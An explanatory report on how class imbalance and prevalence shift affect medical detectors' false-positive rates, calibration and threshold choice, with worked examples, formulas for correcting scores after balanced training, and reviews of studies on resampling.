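# Class imbalance and prevalence shift in medical detection: effects on calibration and false positives

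## What do prevalence, false-positive rate and predictive value measure?

A medical detector is a test or software that separates people who may have a disease from people who probably do not. It might outline suspicious areas on a mammogram or an endoscopy image, compare a blood measurement with a cut-off, or search patient records for signs of illness. Many detectors work under class imbalance, which means that one group greatly outnumbers the other. In a screening programme, for example, perhaps one person in a hundred is ill. Developers, though, often build and test detectors on collections where a tenth or even half of the cases show disease. The drop in the share of ill people when such a detector goes into use is a prevalence shift. It can make most of the detector's alarms wrong when nearly all of them were right before, even though neither the software nor the disease has changed.

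Prevalence is the share of people in a population who have the condition at the time of testing. This report calls the share of positives in a dataset the positive rate, because the dataset's makers may have chosen that share for convenience.

### Four outcomes of a test

Researchers judge a detector by comparing its results with a reference standard, the best available evidence of who is ill, such as a biopsy. A true positive is an ill person whom the detector flags, and a false positive is a healthy person whom it flags. A false negative is an ill person whom it misses, and a true negative is a healthy person whom it does not flag.

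Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, work through the counts for 2,162 men who had a prostate biopsy after a blood test showed a raised level of PSA, a protein that prostate cells make. The detector in this case is only a ratio, PSA density: the PSA level divided by the volume of the prostate. A value of 0.08 or more counts as positive. Of the 499 men with clinically significant cancer, 489 tested positive and 10 negative. Of the 1,663 men without it, 1,400 tested positive and 263 negative. The usual measures follow from these counts:

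- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the detector flags: 489 out of 499, or 98%. Machine-learning researchers call it recall.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the detector does not flag: 263 out of 1,663, or 16%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the detector flags: 1,400 out of 1,663, or 84%. It always equals one minus specificity.
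- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition: 489 out of 1,889, or 26%. Machine-learning researchers call it precision.

Although the ratio had a sensitivity of 98%, a positive result raised a man's chance of having significant cancer only from about 23% (the prevalence among these men) to 26% (the PPV). A negative result was more informative, since 96% of the men who tested negative were free of significant cancer.

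The value 0.08 is the chosen threshold, or operating point, the score at which a case starts to count as positive. Raising the threshold lowers both sensitivity and the false-positive rate, so neither means much unless the threshold is also reported. At a threshold of 0.05, PSA density has a sensitivity of 99.6% and a false-positive rate of 97%. At 0.15, the sensitivity is 72% and the false-positive rate is 43%.

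Many AI detectors produce a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability, and doctors may want to use it as one. Calibration is how closely these scores match observed frequencies. If a detector is well calibrated, about 10% of the cases with a score of 0.10 have the condition. A detector can rank patients correctly and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every score from a well-calibrated detector would keep the patients in the same order but make the probabilities too low.

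### From prevalence to predictive value

PPV depends on prevalence, and simple counting shows how. Suppose that N people take a test. The number of ill people among them is N × prevalence, and the test flags a share of these equal to its sensitivity. The number of healthy people is N × (1 − prevalence), and the test flags a share of these equal to its false-positive rate. To get the PPV, divide the ill people with a positive result by everyone with a positive result. N cancels, which leaves Bayes' rule:

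PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

For example, two groups of 10,000 people might use a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Half of the first group are ill, compared with 1% of the second.

| | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 5,000 | 100 |
| True positives | 4,500 | 90 |
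| False negatives | 500 | 10 |
| People without the condition | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| False positives | 250 | 495 |
| True negatives | 4,750 | 9,405 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| PPV | 95% | 15% |
| False alarms per 1,000 people screened | 25 | 49.5 |
| False alarms per true case found | 0.06 | 5.5 |

The false-positive rate is 5% in both cases. The number of false alarms roughly doubles because there are about twice as many healthy people, but this accounts for only a small part of the fall in PPV. PPV falls mostly because the number of true positives drops from 4,500 to 90. The last two rows of the table give the false-positive burden, the number of false alarms that staff and patients have to deal with. Negative results become more reliable, since only 10 of the 9,415 people who test negative at 1% prevalence are ill.

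Bayes' rule is easier to use in terms of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a prevalence of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. Dividing true positives by false positives gives

odds after a positive test = odds before the test × (sensitivity / false-positive rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a positive result is in an ill person than in a healthy one. For the detector in the table, it is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. If the odds of illness are even before the test, a positive result raises them to 18 to 1, a 95% probability. If they start at 1 to 99, it raises them to 18 to 99, a 15% probability. The likelihood ratio is the same in both groups, and only the starting odds differ. PSA density at its threshold of 0.08 has a likelihood ratio of about 1.16, so a positive result raised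 the odds of disease by only about 16% for the men in the biopsy study.

At 1% prevalence, the odds form implies that the likelihood ratio must be 99 for half of all alarms to be correct. With sensitivity still at 90%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

### Loose uses of "false-positive rate"

People use "false-positive rate" for different fractions. *The right word* (Lumley, 2020), a biostatistician's blog post about COVID tests, lists three: false positives as a share of people without the disease, of positive tests, or of all tests. Lumley finds that the first two are both in common use. In the 1% column of the table, they are 5% and 85%. So when prevalence falls, one writer can correctly report that the detector's false-positive rate stayed at 5%, and another that it jumped from 5% to 85%. Even specialists can easily mix up the definitions. Commenters on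 Lumley's post objected that it had matched one of them with the wrong predictive value.

The false discovery rate is the share of alarms that are false, and it equals one minus PPV. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review of software for detecting drug side effects, gives both formulas and warns that the terms are not interchangeable. It also recommends that developers publish the prevalence and the expected number of false alerts alongside the sensitivity. A hospital can use those figures to work out its own workload, whichever term the developer uses.

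People confuse sensitivity with PPV for a related reason. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, attributes the mistake to what logicians call confusion of the inverse. For example, a dog probably has four legs, but an animal with four legs is probably not a dog. Similarly, an ill person has a 90% chance of testing positive with the detector in the table, but someone who tests positive may have only a 15% chance of being ill.

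### Four places where the share of positives can differ

The share of positive cases can differ across at least four groups: the training set, the validation set, the test set and the new patients a detector is used on after deployment. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes the usual division of the development data into the first three. The software learns its parameters from the training set. Developers use the validation set to check progress during training, and often to choose a threshold. They keep the test set aside until training is over, then use it to estimate performance.

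Prevalence differed between the training, validation and test sets and real clinics in RARE25, a 2025 competition to detect early cancer in images of Barrett's oesophagus. Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that follows long-term acid reflux and raises the risk of cancer, so patients have regular endoscopies. According to the organisers' report (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026, *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*), the training set had 158 images of early cancer or its precursors among 3,095 (5%), the validation set 103 among 1,143 (9%) and the test set 3,232 among 26,408 (12%). The proportion is far lower in real surveillance, because well under 1% of patients develop cancer each year. The organisers therefore kept all the normal test images and repeatedly drew a small random sample of the diseased ones, so that each round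 of scoring had 100 normal images for every diseased one. That ratio is their estimate for clinics, and a hospital with a different mix of patients would need its own.

Collecting data at the natural prevalence is difficult when a disease is rare. At 1% prevalence, 100 positive cases require about 10,000 people. Jaspers and colleagues point out that normal endoscopy images are plentiful but diseased ones are scarce. Confirming a diagnosis also costs money, because it takes an expert's time or a laboratory test. In its guidance for manufacturers, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration accepts that a trial under real clinical conditions may be impractical for a very rare disease, because too many patients would have to enrol.

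Developers respond by enriching their data with more positives than the population would supply, which can greatly reduce the number of examinations they need. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) had 867 Swedish mammography examinations from 2017 from women with cancer. Adding every healthy examination from the same year gave a dataset of almost 41,000 examinations, about 2% of them positive. Using five healthy examinations for each cancer reduced the total to 5,201, 17% of them positive, while keeping every cancer. Other studies use equal numbers of positives and negatives. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a study of how well doctors read scans with and without AI, included all 129 eligible malignant lesions and 129 randomly selected benign ones. Equal groups make comparisons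 between readers more precise, but the researchers caution against applying the study's PPV to ordinary practice.

### Prevalence shift as a formal condition

The random draw in the ultrasound study matters. It changed how many benign lesions there were without favouring any particular kind of benign lesion, and that is the situation the formal definition describes. Write x for what the detector receives, such as an image, and y for whether the condition is present. Then p(y) is the share of positives, and p(x|y) describes how the data look among the ill and among the healthy, each group taken separately. Between a source, such as the training data, and a target, such as a clinic, there is a prevalence shift when

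p_source(y) ≠ p_target(y), while p_source(x|y) = p_target(x|y)

Prevalence shift has several names. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) call it "label shift" in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. *Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation* (2024) uses "prior probability shift", a term that apparently goes back to the statistician Amos Storkey, and also lists "target shift". Castro and colleagues proposed "prevalence shift" because it would mean more to people who work with medical images.

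The assumption that p(x|y) stays fixed is plausible where the disease causes what the detector sees. During an outbreak more people have pneumonia, but pneumonia need not look any different on an X-ray. Lipton and colleagues contrast this with covariate shift, where p(x) changes and the chance of disease given the data, p(y|x), stays the same. Covariate shift would be the wrong model for an outbreak, because a cough is much stronger evidence of pneumonia in an epidemic than in an ordinary month. Besides seasons, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists public health measures, demographic change and new clinical practices as causes of prevalence shift. Castro and colleagues warn that developers can also cause it by rebalancing the classes before training.

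If prevalence changes but p(x|y), the distribution of images x given disease status y, and the threshold stay the same, then sensitivity, specificity and the false-positive rate also stay the same. Lipton and colleagues prove this. The detector's output depends on the disease only through x, so if the images of ill people have the same distribution as before, the same fraction of them will score above the threshold. The same is true of healthy people. The argument also applies to measures that compare scores only between the two groups, such as AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. It does not apply if a hospital changes its scanners or starts to see a different kind of patient, because p(x|y) then changes too.

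PPV changes with prevalence, as the table showed, and calibration changes for the same reason. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray is nine times as common in ill people as in healthy ones. In a balanced dataset, 90% of people with the shadow are ill, and a well-calibrated detector gives their images a score of 0.90. At 1% prevalence, the odds are 9 to 99, so only about 8% of people with the shadow are ill, but the detector still gives 0.90. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect on 30 medical image classification tasks. They started from balanced classes and increased the imbalance in the deployment data until the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance. In a two-class task, a ratio of ten to one still leaves about 9% positives, which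 is a much milder shift than moving from a balanced dataset to a screening programme.

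## What does training on a balanced set do to a detector's scores?

The detector that gave every X-ray with a shadow a score of 0.90 was well calibrated for the balanced dataset it was trained on. Developers often balance their training data even when they have plenty of data at the natural prevalence. At 1% prevalence, software that calls everyone healthy is right 99% of the time, so training for accuracy can produce a detector that almost never flags anyone. Balancing makes the detector flag more people, but it also inflates the scores. In the simplest cases, it inflates them by a known constant, which developers can subtract.

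### Ways to balance a dataset

Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. Developers can balance them in several ways:

- Random undersampling keeps the 100 ill people and a random 100 of the 9,900 healthy ones. It discards 98% of the records.
- Random oversampling keeps everyone and draws ill people again and again until there are 9,900 records of illness. Each ill person then appears about 99 times.
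- SMOTE, short for synthetic minority oversampling technique, adds artificial ill people. The program picks an ill person and one of the most similar other ill people (usually from the nearest five), then places a new case at a random point on the line between them. Halfway between a patient aged 50 and one aged 60, for example, it would place a patient aged 55.
- Class weights leave the records alone but make each ill person count more in the training error, in this case 99 times as much as a healthy person.
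- Balanced batches are common with neural networks, which learn from a small group of images at a time. Developers fill half of each group, or batch, with diseased images.

SMOTE is especially popular. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, counted 34,416 works citing the 2002 paper that introduced SMOTE. Of 289 randomly sampled applications, 37% concerned medical or public-health decisions.

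### The constant that balancing adds

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how far balancing moves a score. Let π be the prevalence, and let LR(x) be the likelihood ratio, this time for all of a person's data x instead of a positive result. The person's odds of illness are LR(x) × π/(1 − π). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

true log-odds = log LR(x) + log[π/(1 − π)]

Random undersampling creates a prevalence shift: the share of ill people changes from π to a training positive rate, π_train, while LR(x) stays the same. A detector that fits its training data well therefore gives

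score log-odds = log LR(x) + log[π_train/(1 − π_train)]

The difference between the two lines does not depend on x:

constant = log[π_train/(1 − π_train)] − log[π/(1 − π)]

With balanced training and 1% prevalence, the constant is 0 − (−4.60) = 4.60, using natural logarithms. Subtracting 4.60 from the log-odds is the same as dividing the odds by 99. A score of 0.50 means odds of 1 to 1, which become 1 to 99, a risk of 1%. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, which become 1 to 1, a risk of 50%.

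| Score after balanced training | True risk at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 91% |

In 2001, Charles Elkan published a general version of this correction, and Gary King and Langche Zeng published one for logistic regression, a standard model that adds up weighted measurements to get the log-odds. In 2015, Andrea Dal Pozzolo and colleagues gave a version for undersampling, which *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) restates. Besides the score, s, this version needs only the share of healthy people that the developers kept, β. The corrected risk is βs/(βs + 1 − s). In the hospital example, β is 1/99, and the results match the table.

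Class weights have the same effect. Take a group of people with identical data, a share r of whom are ill. If each ill person counts w times, the usual training error (log loss) for a score s is

−w × r × log(s) − (1 − r) × log(1 − s)

This is lowest when s/(1 − s) = w × r/(1 − r), so the weight adds log(w) to the log-odds. Developers who combine methods have to add the constants. For example, balanced batches and a class weight of 99 would together give a score of 0.99 to a person whose true risk is 1%.

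### Two bell curves

A simple model shows what the constant does to false alarms. Suppose that a detector measures one quantity. Among healthy people it follows a bell curve centred on 0, and among ill people a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The log-likelihood ratio is then 2x − 2. After balanced training the score reaches 0.5 at x = 1, halfway between the two centres. After training at 1% prevalence it reaches 0.5 only where 2x − 2 = 4.60, which is at x = 3.30. Here is what happens if both detectors flag scores above 0.5 in a population of 10,000 people with a prevalence of 1%:

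| | Balanced training | Training at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement at which the score is 0.5 | 1.00 | 3.30 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 10% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 0.05% |
| True positives | 84 | 10 |
| False positives | 1,571 | 5 |
| PPV | 5% | 67% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The two detectors rank everyone in the same order, so their AUROC is identical. Lowering the second detector's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.01 would make it flag exactly the same people as the first. Neither column's cut-off suits every clinic, and 0.5 has no special medical meaning. The scores differ a great deal, however. After balanced training, the average score in this population is 0.23, although only 1% of the people are ill.

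The model also helps explain why so many papers report that balancing works. Intharah and colleagues found that the most common measure in 71 studies of balancing methods was the G-mean, the square root of sensitivity times specificity. For two bell curves of equal width, the G-mean is highest at the halfway point, which is where balanced training puts the 0.5 cut-off. In the table it is 0.84 for the first detector and 0.31 for the second. A researcher who compared them on G-mean alone would see a large improvement that came only from the different cut-off.

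### Tests on patient data

*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) began the recent criticism of balancing. The researchers predicted which ovarian tumours were malignant in 3,369 premenopausal women, all of whom had surgery and a diagnosis confirmed by laboratory examination of the tissue. The training set had 2,695 women, 518 of them (19.2%) with a malignant tumour. The researchers fitted two kinds of logistic regression to the original data and to versions balanced by undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE. They tested the eight models on the other 674 women, at the natural positive rate.

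Balancing distorted the scores without improving the ranking of patients; the AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without it. The researchers measured the distortion with the calibration intercept, which is the number that must be added to every log-odds score to make predictions correct on average. Zero is ideal, and a negative intercept means the scores are too high. The intercepts were 0.05 and 0.06 without balancing, but between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. The formula gives about −1.44, the log-odds of 19.2%. With a shift of that size, a woman whose true risk is 20% gets a score of about 0.51.

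Balancing raised sensitivity at a cut-off of 0.5 from about 30% to around 70%, while specificity fell from 96% to around 76%. But lowering the unbalanced model's cut-off to 0.192 gave similar results. If doctors had read the balanced model's inflated scores as risks and referred every woman above 0.3 for specialist surgery, the harm of unnecessary referrals would have outweighed the benefit of finding cancers.

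The team also simulated patients with event rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. After balancing, the median intercepts were at or below −4.5, −2.1 and −0.7, while the formula gives −4.60, −2.20 and −0.85. Re-estimating the intercept on the original training data brought it back to nearly zero. The exception was a model with 24 predictors and, after undersampling, about 25 people in each group. With so few people, a combination of predictors can separate the groups perfectly by chance, and ordinary logistic regression then has no stable solution.

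Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested whether the result holds beyond a simple model like logistic regression. They used ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and a range of models, including neural networks and combinations of decision trees. Balancing lowered the AUROC by a median of 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method. It raised the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, by 0.029 to 0.080, which means worse predictions.

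The table below compares the formula with the intercepts that Andersen and colleagues measured. The first column of figures is the log-odds of each event rate, and the other three are the measured intercepts.

| Prediction task and model | Formula | Under-sampling | Over-sampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease (11.1%), logistic regression | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
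| Self-reported diabetes (13.9%), neural network | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes (4.0%), XGBoost | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes (4.0%), AutoGluon | −3.18 | −3.51 | −1.36 | −2.04 |
| Death in intensive care within 48 hours (4.6%), gradient boosting | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

XGBoost is a form of gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and AutoGluon automatically trains and combines several models. The formula works well for logistic regression with every balancing method used. It is also roughly right for every model after undersampling, but it often fails for the more flexible models after oversampling or SMOTE.

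A likely reason is memorisation. Oversampling adds many copies of the same few ill people to the training set, and a flexible model can give high scores to a tiny region around each of them. New patients rarely fall inside these regions, so their scores rise by much less than the constant. In the intensive care example, a hospital that subtracted 3.03 after SMOTE would get risk estimates that were far too low.

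### When subtracting the constant is not enough

The derivation assumes that balancing leaves the distribution of data within each group unchanged and that the model is calibrated for the data used to train it. Random undersampling meets the first assumption, but SMOTE does not, because it adds artificial patients whose values fall between those of real ones. Undersampling can also violate the first assumption if developers choose which healthy people to keep, for example only those who look most like patients. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found in experiments on five public datasets that the formula corrected the scores after undersampling but not after SMOTE.

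Undersampling can still harm calibration more than SMOTE does. In the same experiments, SMOTE increased the calibration error by only 0.009 on average, while undersampling raised it from 0.008 to 0.395 in a dataset with 70 negatives for every positive. The paper attributes this increase largely to the small number of cases left for training. But the constant alone can account for much of it, since at that ratio it would produce an error of about 0.22 in the two-bell-curve model. Subtracting the constant can remove only the part of the error it causes.

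Small or repetitive training sets cause a different problem, which shows up in the calibration slope. The slope is the factor by which to multiply the log-odds so that high and low predictions are equally reliable. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated. Subtracting a constant shifts all the log-odds equally, so it doesn't change the slope.

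In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) simulated 18 situations, with event rates of 50%, 20% and 2%, and tested six types of model with four balancing methods. On average, balancing did not improve calibration in any of these situations. In the situation they report in most detail, which had an event rate of 2%, XGBoost had a median calibration slope of 0.84 without balancing, 0.52 after undersampling and 0.25 after oversampling. Correcting the intercept removed the average overestimate, but with a slope of 0.25 the log-odds were still four times too spread out.

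Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, need particular care. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* applied the 2015 formula to forests trained on undersampled data. The average corrected risk changed with the number of predictors considered at each branch of a tree. With a valid correction, that average should equal the true prevalence whatever the number of predictors.

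A more flexible repair is to fit a new curve from scores to risks, using patients at the natural prevalence. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with an adjustable intercept and slope, and isotonic regression fits any curve that never goes down. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, a single step of this kind reduced calibration error by up to 66%, with almost no change in AUROC. In *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) show that Platt scaling may be suitable after undersampling if it could also have calibrated the same model trained on the full data, but they advise against using it without checking.

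A recalibration curve cannot restore information that the model has lost. In the undiagnosed diabetes data of Andersen and colleagues, SMOTE reduced AutoGluon's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.73. Recalibration can make the model's scores match observed rates on average, but it cannot rank the patients more accurately.

A correction that suits the model can work well. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, derived one for random undersampling and oversampling and tested it in simulations and on data from a large stroke trial. The corrected models were generally better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and ranked patients equally well. To apply any of these corrections, developers must know the prevalence where the detector will be used or estimate it separately.

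Many developers never find out whether their scores need correction. *Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models* (Abdelhay, Shatnawi and colleagues, 2025), a plan for a review of the field, reports that fewer than one in ten of the studies already screened gave any calibration figures. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure* (2026), a study from Vietnam, did give them. Its models had calibration intercepts between −1.00 and −1.91, which the researchers attributed to aggressive balancing. The test set included only 13 deaths, so the exact figures are uncertain.

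### Balancing before splitting the data

Inflated scores do not change the AUROC, but the common mistake of balancing the data before splitting it can raise the AUROC dramatically. Developers should first set aside the test patients and then balance only the training set. If they oversample before the split, copies of the same ill person can end up in both the training and test sets. Using SMOTE before the split causes a subtler leak, because an artificial patient in the training set may be very similar to a real patient in the test set. In both cases, the AUROC is too high because the model is tested on cases that were effectively in its training data.

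Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, measured how much resampling before cross-validation inflates the AUROC in radiomics, which uses numerical features from medical scans, such as the texture of a tumour, to make predictions. Demircioğlu trained models on 15 public datasets, resampling either before or after the data were split for cross-validation. Resampling before the split raised the AUROC by up to 0.34 with methods that add cases, but by no more than about 0.04 with undersampling. In a simulation with random outcomes, where the true AUROC was 0.5, resampling before the split produced AUROCs of up to 0.90.

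The paper cites a published study of 9,738 patients with thyroid cancer, 212 of whom had tumours in the lungs. The researchers balanced the data before training and reported an AUROC of 0.99 with oversampling and 0.85 with undersampling. Demircioğlu attributes the gap to the leak, since undersampling creates no new cases that could carry information from the test set.

Estimates vary for how often researchers make the mistake of resampling the whole dataset before splitting it. Demircioğlu found it likely in 5 of 34 radiomics papers from 2023 (15%). Intharah and colleagues read 110 applications of SMOTE and similar methods from many fields. They found the mistake in 46, and the order was not reported in another 23. After adjusting for the number of papers in each period, they estimate that the mistake occurs in 37% of applications (95% interval 26% to 48%). They could not obtain every paper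 in their sample, so the true share may differ. Researchers assessed calibration in only 2 of the 110 applications.

### The case for balancing

Some models rank patients better after balancing. In the simulations by Carriero and colleagues with a 2% event rate, undersampling raised the median AUROC of support vector machines, which look for a boundary between two groups, from 0.71 to 0.84. Random forests improved from 0.78 to 0.82. But ordinary logistic regression reached 0.84 without any balancing, so switching to it would have worked as well as undersampling. Andersen and colleagues saw one clear gain, for a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. Undersampling raised its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91, but its AUPRC, the area under the curve of PPV against sensitivity, fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

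Intharah and colleagues ran a broader comparison of 636 combinations of dataset and model. SMOTE beat training on the original data in 83.5% of them by G-mean, but in only 49.7% by AUROC and 34.3% by AUPRC. They also describe an earlier benchmark by György Kovács that was more favourable to SMOTE, which raised average AUROC over 104 datasets from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees. That benchmark did not include strong tree ensembles, which seem to benefit least.

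*Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance* (2023), a study of hospital readmissions, found that balancing increased sensitivity but made the scores too high. The researchers argue that such a model can still be useful if doctors only want to separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones. But lowering the cut-off on a model trained on the original data might have raised sensitivity just as much.

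Developers have a stronger practical reason to balance the data when they train neural networks on images. At 1% prevalence, about 72% of random batches of 32 images contain no diseased image, so in most training steps the network learns nothing about what disease looks like. Balanced batches avoid this, but they repeat the same diseased images many times, which makes the network more likely to memorise them.

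Developers can use balanced data for just part of the training. A neural network first turns an image into features, then combines them into a score. Intharah and colleagues describe work by Bingyi Kang and colleagues (2020), who trained networks on the natural mix of images and then retrained only the final step on balanced data. This worked better than balancing from the start, which suggests that a network can learn useful features without balanced data. However, the experiments used everyday photographs with many categories, and a subtle early cancer may be harder to learn from a handful of examples.

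Other methods change the training error instead of the mix of images. Focal loss gives less weight to cases that the network already classifies correctly with confidence, so that thousands of easy healthy images do not dominate training. Because the weight depends on the score, the distortion varies, and subtracting the same number from every log-odds score cannot correct it. At a common setting (a focusing parameter of 2, without class weights), the error is lowest when a case with a true risk of 1% gets a score of about 0.15 and a case with a true risk of 50% gets 0.50.

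Logit-adjusted loss is easier to undo. During training, developers add the log-odds of the prevalence to the network's output before they calculate the error. Without this added term, the output approximates log LR(x), the same score that balanced training would give. To turn it into a risk, developers add the log-odds of the prevalence back.

Most of the evidence against balancing comes from tables of patient data, and Intharah and colleagues explicitly limit their advice to such tables. The derivation of the constant applies equally to images, but it is less certain whether large image networks are calibrated well enough for subtracting the constant to work, and whether balancing helps them find rare disease. Controlled studies on medical images are scarce. *Deep learning model calibration for improving performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification* (2022) comes close. It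 used a balanced collection to create datasets with different shares of diseased images, then compared methods of repairing the scores. The best method varied by dataset. A more direct test would train the same network on the same scans with and without balancing, subtract the constant, and compare both versions at the natural prevalence.

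## Does a threshold chosen on one dataset work at another prevalence?

Developers usually choose a detector's threshold on a validation set with a much higher prevalence of disease than the clinic will see. If only the prevalence differs, the detector will keep its sensitivity and specificity at the clinic. Whether the threshold is still the best one depends on how the developers chose it, and under most of the usual rules it is not.

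### Eight rules at two prevalences

The rules are easy to compare in the two-bell-curve model, where the measurement centres on 0 in healthy people and 2 in ill people. Suppose the developers have a very large validation set with 20% positives, and the clinic has a prevalence of 1%.

| Rule | Threshold at 20% | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | PPV at 20% | PPV at 1%, same threshold | Threshold under the same rule at 1% | Sensitivity at that threshold |
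|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 1.69 | 62% | 4.5% | 77% | 12% | 3.30 | 10% |
| Highest F1 | 1.39 | 73% | 8.2% | 69% | 8% | 2.47 | 32% |
| Highest Youden's index | 1.00 | 84% | 16% | 57% | 5% | 1.00 | 84% |
| Sensitivity of 90% | 0.72 | 90% | 24% | 49% | 4% | 0.72 | 90% |
| Specificity of 95% | 1.64 | 64% | 5% | 76% | 11% | 1.64 | 64% |
| PPV of 50% | 0.76 | 89% | 22% | 50% | 4% | 2.90 | 18% |
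| Call-back rate of 10% | 2.16 | 44% | 1.6% | 88% | 22% | 1.32 | 75% |
| Lowest cost, if a missed case is as bad as 20 false alarms | 0.20 | 96% | 42% | 36% | 2% | 1.80 | 58% |

The table has no row for the default cut-off of 0.5 because its position depends on how the model was trained. If the scores are calibrated for the validation set, 0.5 is the threshold with the highest accuracy. After balanced training, it falls at 1.00, the same position as the threshold that maximizes Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one).

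Youden's index, a fixed sensitivity and a fixed specificity each give the same threshold at both prevalences, because none of these criteria depends on how many people are ill. The threshold may still be a bad choice for the clinic. With sensitivity fixed at 90%, about 96% of the clinic's alarms would be false.

Keeping PPV at 50% requires a higher threshold, which cuts sensitivity from 89% to 18%. Keeping the call-back rate fixed requires a lower threshold, because there are fewer ill people to call back and the clinic has to fill the remaining places mostly with healthy people. A fixed rate may suit a clinic with a set number of appointments, but it doesn't account for whether the extra appointments are worthwhile.

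### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed case, including harm to patients as well as money. For a person whose risk of illness is r, flagging costs (1 − r) × C_FP on average, and not flagging costs r × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

r > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed case is as bad as 20 false alarms, doctors should flag anyone with a risk above 1/21, or 4.8%. This threshold does not depend on prevalence, so any clinic can use it if the scores are calibrated for its own patients. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a single decision requires less than full calibration, because each person's score only has to fall on the same side of the cut-off as their actual risk. If the prevalence is uncertain, the scores have to be reliable over a wider range.

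The evidence needed to reach a risk of 4.8% does depend on prevalence. By Bayes' rule, with π for the prevalence, the same rule in terms of the likelihood ratio is

LR(x) > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π)/π

The likelihood-ratio cut-off is 4/20 = 0.2 at the validation set's prevalence of 20% and 99/20 = 4.95 at the clinic's prevalence of 1%. The evidence of illness must therefore be about 25 times as strong at the clinic, which raises the threshold in the model from 0.20 to 1.80. A score of 0.55 calibrated for the validation set corresponds to a risk of 4.8% at the clinic.

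The old threshold of 0.20 works badly at the clinic. Among 10,000 people there, 100 of them ill, it misses only 4 cases but produces about 4,200 false alarms. If each missed case counts as 20 false alarms, the weighted total is about 4,250, more than twice the 2,000 that would result from testing nobody. A threshold of 1.80 reduces the total to about 1,200.

Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats (2012), in *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, calculated the same trade-off for two blood tests for latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not made the person ill. One test had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 99%, and the other had 88% and 86%, mainly because the manufacturers had set different thresholds. In the United States, where 4.7% of people had the infection, switching to the more sensitive test would produce 37.7 extra false positives for each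 extra true positive. In the Ivory Coast, where 54.6% had it, the switch would produce 1.5. The two ratios differ only because of prevalence, since Bentley and colleagues assumed the same sensitivity and specificity in every country. They argue that countries should set thresholds locally, although manufacturers usually set one for the whole world.

### The costs implied by accuracy, Youden's index and F1

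Developers who choose a threshold by accuracy treat a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, perhaps without noticing. This puts the cut-off at a risk of 50%. At 1% prevalence, hardly anyone in the model reaches that risk, so the most accurate threshold, 3.30, is only slightly more accurate than flagging nobody (99.05% compared with 99.00%).

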